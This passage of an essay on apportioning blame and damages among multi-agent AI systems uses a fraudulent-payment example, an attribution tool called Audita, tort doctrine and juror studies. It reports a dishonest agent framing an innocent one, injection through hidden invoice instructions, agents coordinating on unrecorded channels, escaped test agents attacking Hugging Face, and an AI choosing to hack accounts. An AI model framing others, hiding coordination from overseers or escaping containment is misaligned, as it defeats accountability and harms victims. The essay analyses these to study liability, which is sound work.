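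R2's report was half responsible for the loss whatever R2's instructions were. R2 is culpable if the register required it to act on fraud warnings, but if the register only required it to copy the account number from the invoice accurately, it did its job.

When nobody has written the duties down, investigators supply their own. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark the steps that caused failures in a set of agent runs and describe what the agent should have done instead. The experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60 percent of cases. In one illustration, an analyst faults a step because they expect the team to search the web first, while another accepts it because they think it reasonable to start by writing code.

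### Making an innocent agent decisive

A dishonest agent can exploit any method that assigns blame based only on causation. Suppose R1 and R2 both report the right account number, but a dishonest agent controls the payment. It secretly pays the thief if R1 has sent a report, citing that report as the reason, and pays the supplier otherwise. The thief gets the money but would not have if R1 had stayed silent, so R1 is a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. An honest replay will confirm this. Signing the messages doesn't help, because nobody has forged any.

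The dishonest agent can even do this by making its own conduct less dangerous. In one of Du and Chen's simulations, a robot is speeding towards a corridor, and an innocent agent has properly sent another machine there. If the dishonest agent followed its registered plan, it would send a third machine into the corridor and make a collision inevitable. Instead, it sends a harmless command, so the collision depends on the innocent agent's route.

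Du and Chen staged these two attacks in 600 incidents. The innocent agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable. They also prove that Audita can find an agent culpable only if that agent's own signed conduct, or its failure to send a required message, broke a registered duty. They acknowledge that this result follows almost directly from their definition of culpability, but the guarantee is still valuable to an agent's maker, who otherwise has no defence against a replay that correctly shows the agent to be decisive.

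The guarantee doesn't protect an agent that breaks its duty because someone tricked it. If R1 skips a required check because of a hidden instruction in an invoice, R1's own record shows the breach, and Audita finds R1 culpable. Language models are vulnerable to this kind of manipulation, so an attacker may find it easier to cause a real breach than to make a well-behaved agent decisive.

Audita can also identify who set up the innocent agent. It compares the dishonest agent's conduct with a reference policy and looks for the smallest set of departures that made the innocent agent decisive. The reference policy is another baseline, and Du and Chen note that changing it can change the finding.

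Attacks on the record itself are easier to resist. In 450 tests, forged entries always framed an innocent agent when the log was unsigned, but had no effect on the signed record. Audita can't prevent deletions, but it shows whose message is missing and reports a range for the degree of responsibility. For example, if R2's false report had been deleted, R1's degree of responsibility would be between 1/2 and 1, depending on whether R2's report was part of the cause.

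Messages that never enter the record are a harder problem. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the agents' coordination to unrecorded channels, about 16 percent of the responsibility became invisible, although Audita didn't shift it to anyone else. This concern is realistic because the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not meant them to have. An attack on that scale would also be far too large for Audita's exact search, which takes roughly twice as long with each additional possible cause, from about one second for 8 causes to about a minute for 14.

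### Honest errors

R1 is not culpable in the table of verdicts because it followed its duties and a perfect forgery fooled it. The company might want a stricter standard that condemns every agent whose wrong answer caused a loss. Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can do this and also clear every agent that acted properly. R1 acted properly and its wrong answer caused a loss, so any standard must fail one of the two requirements, whether it condemns R1 or clears it.

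This part of the proof is simple, and it mostly shows that failing to do the job and getting the wrong answer are different kinds of fault. A second part explains why a cleverer standard wouldn't help. Suppose an auditor could apply a standard to any record and find an agent at fault exactly when its answer was wrong. Someone could then take any problem, write consistent reasoning that leads to a proposed answer, and use the standard to find out whether the answer was right. The auditor would therefore have to be able to solve every problem the agents were given.

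An investigator can overcome this limit with evidence from outside the record, such as a phone call to the real supplier. Such evidence would prove that R1's number was wrong, but the company would still have to decide whether to blame an agent for a mistake it had no duty to avoid.

The limit also means that the company shouldn't take a finding of "not culpable" as evidence that an agent is any good. For example, one of the duties in the arithmetic test required a solver's final answer to match its own working. A solver can meet that duty even when its reasoning is bad, as long as its answer is consistent with that reasoning.

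### Who should write the duties

The company that sets up the chain is the obvious choice to write the agents' duties. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore, asks organisations that deploy agents to define responsibilities clearly, including those of outside parties. But the company stands to gain from strict duties. If its register said that K must never approve a false number, K would be culpable for every loss it failed to stop, however good the forgery. If K's maker wrote the register instead, it could require K only to count the digits.

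An outside standard would be more neutral. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, but acknowledges that vague duties such as reasonable care are hard to apply to AI. This test is sensible for deciding whether to install K, but it is harder to apply to one payment, because a competent human checker also misses some false numbers and a single log doesn't show how often K misses them. A duty to open the contract and compare the account numbers is better for an investigator to apply, because the log shows whether K did so.

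Industry standards could supply such duties, but they might also excuse poor performance that is common across the industry, as comparison with a typical replacement does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that following accepted practice could help a developer's defence, but that the practice must itself withstand "logical scrutiny". Even if every checker on the market skipped the contract, a court could still examine whether the omission was justified.

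*Acting with AI* (2026) places the duty on the developer instead. Its proposed "Reasonable Agent Standard" requires a system's design to enforce the norms of cooperation, for example by verifying the user's constraints. An investigator applying this standard to the lost payment would ask why K's maker built a checker that could approve a number without opening the contract.

The fairest arrangement is probably for the company and the makers to agree on specific duties before the chain starts work, and for all of them to sign the register. Audita already lets the operator, the makers and the insurer sign the sealed record jointly, so that none of them can rewrite it.

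Even with a good register, there may be no agent to blame for a loss. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm and no single step is decisive. If a perfect forgery had fooled both research agents and K's only duty had been to count the digits, every agent would have done its job and the thief would still have taken the 90,000 dollars. The company would have to ask why it had designed a chain in which nobody had a duty to open the contract.

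## From causal findings to shares of damages

An AI agent can't pay damages, so a court that holds R1, R2 and K responsible for the lost payment has to decide how much each agent's maker owes. If a different company made each agent and K's maker is insolvent, the court also has to decide who bears the part of the loss that K's maker can't pay.

### Dividing a loss among the makers

Under the Third Restatement, the court first divides whatever damages it can by causation. Suppose R2 also leaked a price list, without any other agent's involvement, and the leak cost the company another 10,000 dollars. R2's maker alone would owe that 10,000. The 90,000 dollars is harder to divide because it left in a single payment, which required both a false report and K's failure to object. The court therefore divides it by *comparative responsibility*, giving each party a percentage of the fault.

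Suppose a jury assigns 10 percent of the fault to R1's maker, 40 percent to R2's and 50 percent to K's. Their shares of the 90,000 dollars in damages are then 9,000, 36,000 and 45,000. K's maker can't pay, so how much the company recovers, and from whom, depends on the liability rule. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the main American rules as background to an experiment with mock jurors. Under *proportionate liability*, each defendant owes only its own share, so the company doesn't recover the 45,000 assigned to K's maker. Under *joint and several liability*, the company can collect the full 90,000 from any defendant that is partly at fault, even R1's maker. Some states compromise by making a defendant liable for the full amount only if it has at least 51 percent of the fault.

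A defendant that pays more than its share can usually recover some of the money from the others. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California appeal court divided an insolvent party's share between two others, who were 10 and 40 percent at fault. It did so in proportion to their fault rather than equally, so their shares became 20 and 80 percent.

| Rule | R1's maker pays | R2's maker pays | Company loses |
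|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | 9,000 | 36,000 | 45,000 |
| Joint and several, after R1's and R2's makers settle up | 18,000 | 72,000 | 0 |
| Joint and several, if R2's maker is insolvent too | 90,000 | 0 | 0 |

The company may also be at fault, since it used a program that pays unless K objects. Suppose the jury assigns 20 percent of the fault to the company, 10 to R1's maker, 20 to R2's and 50 to K's. Under *comparative negligence*, the company's claim falls to 72,000 dollars. Under the older rule of *contributory negligence*, it gets nothing, because any fault by the victim defeats the claim. A victim may also have to absorb part of an insolvent defendant's share, as happened in another California case, *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983). If K's maker were insolvent, splitting its 45,000 dollars in proportion to the others' fault would cost the company another 18,000, for a total loss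 of 36,000.

The companies' contracts could change all of these figures. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model's developer and the business that deploys it can agree beforehand on how to share such losses.

### Where a causal score could enter

Under the Restatement, a jury setting the percentages should consider both the nature of each party's conduct and how strongly that conduct was connected to the harm. A Shapley share or a degree of responsibility could be evidence about the strength of that connection.

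The two measures can lead to very different payments. Under the duty baseline, K's Shapley share is two thirds. Its degree of responsibility is 1 and each research agent's is 1/2, so K's share is one half when the degrees are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the jury adopted one of these figures unchanged in a state with the 51 percent rule, and only K's maker could pay. K's maker would owe 90,000 dollars with the Shapley share and 45,000 with the rescaled degree.

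Neither measure determines who was culpable. Suppose a perfect forgery fooled R1, and the jury finds that R1's maker did nothing wrong. R1's Shapley share of $15,000 then has to go to someone else, and an expert witness could recalculate the shares in at least three ways.

| How the expert treats R1 | K's maker | R2's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Drops R1 and rescales the other two shares | 72,000 | 18,000 |
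| Imagines that R1 reported the right number | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Treats R1's false report as a fixed fact | 90,000 | 0 |

The last option is the hardest to defend. R2 ignored a fraud warning, but its maker would pay nothing because another agent had made an honest mistake. Rescaling is at least familiar, since courts usually do the same with an insolvent party's share. But that practice allocates unpaid money and doesn't show how much R2 contributed.

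If a court treated agents like employees, it could also add up the shares of fault of a maker's agents in the chain, and the maker could cross a liability threshold that none of the agents would reach alone. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two shares because employers are liable for their employees' wrongs, and the total of 64 percent exceeded the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability.

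### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars K's maker from arguing that K caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can present evidence that others were at fault. K's maker could therefore argue that the company would have lost the money even with no checker. AB 316 doesn't specify a baseline, so a court would have to take one from ordinary negligence law. That law favours the duty baseline because, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, it holds people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of "ordinary care or skill".

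Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence. On a plain reading, all of them do, because each developed an AI system that allegedly caused the harm. It is harder to say whether K's maker can blame R2, an agent it neither built nor used. The law lets a defendant point to the fault of another "person or entity", and R2 is probably neither, so K's maker would have to show that R2's maker, or someone else, did something wrong. If R2's maker had taken every reasonable precaution, there might be nobody to bear R2's share of the damages.

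Colorado has a law on dividing fault, but it covers only some discrimination claims. Nguyen and colleagues report that once it takes effect in January 2027, courts will divide fault between the developers and deployers of automated decision systems according to their relative fault.

### The EU's rules for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. It will apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the date as 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed it to 8 December.

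The company could not use these rules to recover its 90,000 dollars, because only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. The rules exclude property and data used for professional purposes. But if the payment were for a hospital's oxygen and a patient was injured after the supplier stopped delivering, the patient could sue the makers of any defective agents.

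A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to do so. This counts against K's maker, because the court would judge K by what a checker is for, however often K normally fails. The court can't find K defective merely because a better checker exists, so comparing K with the best replacement isn't enough to show a defect.

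The patient must prove the defect, the injury and the causal link, but under the directive a court presumes the defect or the causal link in some cases. It presumes a defect if, for example, the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. It presumes causation if the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. It can also presume either one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

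Makers can rebut these presumptions, and R1's maker might try by showing that R2's false report would have caused the same loss. The directive's articles don't include a test of causation for this situation, so the national court would have to choose one. Under a strict but-for test, the presumption would do little to solve the problem of redundant agents.

Once several makers are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. A maker can't reduce what it owes because a third party's act contributed to the damage, but it can if the patient was at fault. The maker that pays can then seek money from the others under national law. So R2's maker, not the patient, would bear the risk of K's maker being insolvent.

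### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The case avoids dividing blame among hundreds of agents because the state is suing the company that ran them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The complaint describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable" and talk of rogue AI as a distraction.

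The state's implied baseline is therefore a company that contained and monitored its tests properly. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. His argument is close to using a replacement baseline, which can excuse failings common across an industry.

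Even if the state wins, we may learn little from the case about how to apportion damages. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that it wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations, not on anyone's share of the harm to Hugging Face.

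### Agents that meet during the job

OpenAI ran all the agents in that case. Srinivasan argues that three existing doctrines would be hard to apply if a coordinating agent from a fourth company had instead picked R1, R2 and K while handling the payment. The rules on component parts assume that somebody chose the parts in advance, which would not have happened. An employer's liability for its employees depends on who authorised the work, which is unclear when one company's agent hires another's. Joint liability for a shared wrong requires evidence of what each participant did.

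The EU's directive has a similar gap. A manufacturer is responsible for a defective component if it integrated the component, or authorised or consented to someone else integrating it. The coordinator's maker might argue that it had never heard of K. A court could answer that anyone who builds an agent to choose partners has consented to its choices, but the directive doesn't mention such agents.

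Srinivasan proposes three default rules that lawmakers could adopt: joint and several liability, proportional fault, or a presumption that the coordinator's maker is primarily responsible. Under the presumption, the coordinator's maker would owe the company 90,000 dollars unless it could show that others were to blame. Although the coordinator only handed out the work, its maker can limit which agents the coordinator hires and require them to keep records, which neither the company nor R1's maker can easily do. I think the presumption is a reasonable starting point if the coordinator's maker can recover money from the others afterwards. Otherwise, the makers of careless research agents would have little reason to improve them.

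*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) suggests other models. Under the American scheme for cleaning up toxic waste, each contributor is liable unless it proves otherwise. Vaccine makers instead pay a tax on every dose into a compensation fund, which settles about 60 percent of its awards without finding that the vaccine caused the injury. If one agent-handled payment in 10,000 lost 90,000 dollars, a fee of 9 dollars per payment would cover the losses. No one would need to choose a baseline, but a careful checker would pay as much as a careless one unless the fee depended on its record.

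Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law needs only targeted refinements, and compares causation by AI to medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether proper treatment would have helped the patient. The comparison fits K well, since a checker that misses half of all false numbers resembles a treatment that works half the time. It is less helpful when the claimant can't find out which companies' agents took part.

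### Records of who did what

Srinivasan would therefore require a log entry at every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. A shared standard for agents' identities would connect each entry to a company. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would use such evidence to draw a causal graph of the people, organisations and AI systems involved. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches others that copy protected material on a large scale. The graph would help a court trace the copying back to the choices of the user, the deployer and the developer. It would also include each system's safeguards, as evidence of whether those parties took enough care.

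Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want records from which one can calculate responsibility. They define a party's causal contribution as

contribution = Pr(harm in the actual run) − Pr(harm with that party's decisions removed or neutralised)

If a party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, its responsibility is proportional to this number; otherwise, it is zero. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions that could have prevented the harm or compensated for it, such as standards bodies.

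This is a leave-one-out measure, so it has the usual problem with redundant agents. If neutralising K means silencing it, all three makers of the agents in the lost payment have a contribution of zero, and the institutions bear the whole loss. But if one company had made both R1 and R2, removing its decisions would have prevented the loss, so its contribution would be 1. Two companies can therefore escape responsibility for conduct that would make a single company fully responsible. In this case, the definition fails to do what Hu and colleagues intend, which is to stop parties from hiding behind a complex system.

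They also tested programs that watch an agent's run and warn when it is likely to fail. On four benchmarks, the trained monitors did much better than chance and better than a language model without special training. Such warnings could be very useful for stopping a payment in time, but a warning sign isn't necessarily a cause. When their monitor flags a poorly chosen search query, they blame the search skill's developer for not setting clear limits, but the monitor's accuracy doesn't support that attribution.

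Hu and colleagues consider the objection that record-keeping is expensive, which favours large companies and slows the release of useful systems. They reply that the main obstacle to wider use of agents is a lack of trust. This may be true, but it doesn't show that detailed logs would create enough trust to justify their cost to a small maker. They also consider the objection that people will disagree about how much weight each kind of responsibility should get. They reply that it is better to record the chosen weights openly before deployment. This reply is more convincing, and it applies equally to the choice of baseline.

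Makers may also worry that logs would expose trade secrets. Under the EU's directive, a court can order a maker to disclose evidence, but only what is necessary, and the court can protect confidential information.

### How mock jurors divide the fault

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases in which generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

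Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 judgments these participants made when they could no longer blame the AI (73 percent), the deployer took on less than the AI's full share and the victim's or user's share rose. Some of these participants scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 of 95 judgments (27 percent), the victim or user gained more than proportional scaling would give.

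One participant first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. With the AI excluded, the deployer's share fell to 30 percent, while the victim's rose to 25 and the user's to 45. For a loss of 90,000 dollars under comparative negligence, the change would cost the victim 13,500 dollars.

In the last stage, the researchers explained the rules for dividing damages and showed participants how their percentages would affect what each party paid. Some learned a rule with a sharp cutoff, such as joint and several liability for defendants with at least 51 percent of the fault. Learning such a rule made participants 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points more likely to finish on the side of the cutoff that favoured the victim, depending on the rule. No single rule's effect was statistically significant, but the pooled effect was 3.9 points (95 percent confidence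 interval 0.3 to 7.6).

A few changes looked strategic. One participant raised the deployer's fault from 10 percent to exactly 51 and justified this with an assumption that wasn't in the case. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could extend joint and several liability to negligent deployers and users of generative AI without jurors inventing fault to help victims. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the confidence interval for the 51 percent rule reached almost 15 points, and real juries deliberate.

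The participants were more consistent in ranking the parties than in assigning them shares. The researchers asked them whether each party had contributed to the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and was able to prevent it. A party with more of these features got at least as much fault as one with fewer in 84 percent of comparisons. But two parties with identical features got shares within 10 points of each other only 37 percent of the time. The Shapley value's symmetry axiom would give R1 and R2 equal shares, but a jury might well give them different shares even if they had behaved in the same way.

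### Users, AI systems and developers

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants, 50 in the first and about 160 in each of the others. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides on its own to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants on average rated the AI 80 as a cause of the losses and the user 42, a fairly large difference (*d* = 0.78, where 0.8 is conventionally large). The average blame ratings were 78 for the AI and 45 for the user (*d* = 0.66).

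The result reversed when the user ordered the hacking. Participants then rated the user as more of a cause than the AI (82 to 62, *d* = 0.52), and the gap in blame was wider (87 to 47, *d* = 0.96). Adding a careless developer to the story lowered their ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI.

In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the hacking itself, the user's score as a cause fell from 51 to 25. They report that the AI's score also fell, from 80 to 69, but 69 is the score for the language model alone. The tool scored 78, almost the same as the undivided AI. So describing one system as two agents made the user look less responsible but barely changed the score of the part that carried out the hacking. The scores being compared come from separate experiments,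 whose participants had average ages of about 38 and 45, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

These ratings also give some evidence about which baselines people use. Carro and Lagnado asked participants how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution, which is the absence baseline. In the basic story, the answers fit the blame ratings, since participants thought the losses much less likely without the AI (16 out of 100) than without the user (38). When the user ordered the hacking, the answers were nearly equal (22 without the AI, 24 without the user), yet the user got almost twice as much blame as the AI. Participants therefore can't have relied on the absence baseline alone.

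A duty baseline fits some of the other results better. Participants rated the developer about equally whether it had found the danger in testing and released the AI anyway, or had never run the tests. Both developers fall short of one that tested properly and acted on the results. Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors also judged parties against reasonable care, and some applied that standard to the AI. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers had taught the jurors that standard.

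When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, a human who carried out an order to hack bank accounts scored 87 for blame, and an AI that carried out the same order scored 47. Neither baseline easily explains this gap. They suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse. If a jury thought that K could not have objected, it would in effect be comparing K's silence with K's absence, and K's maker would owe nothing.
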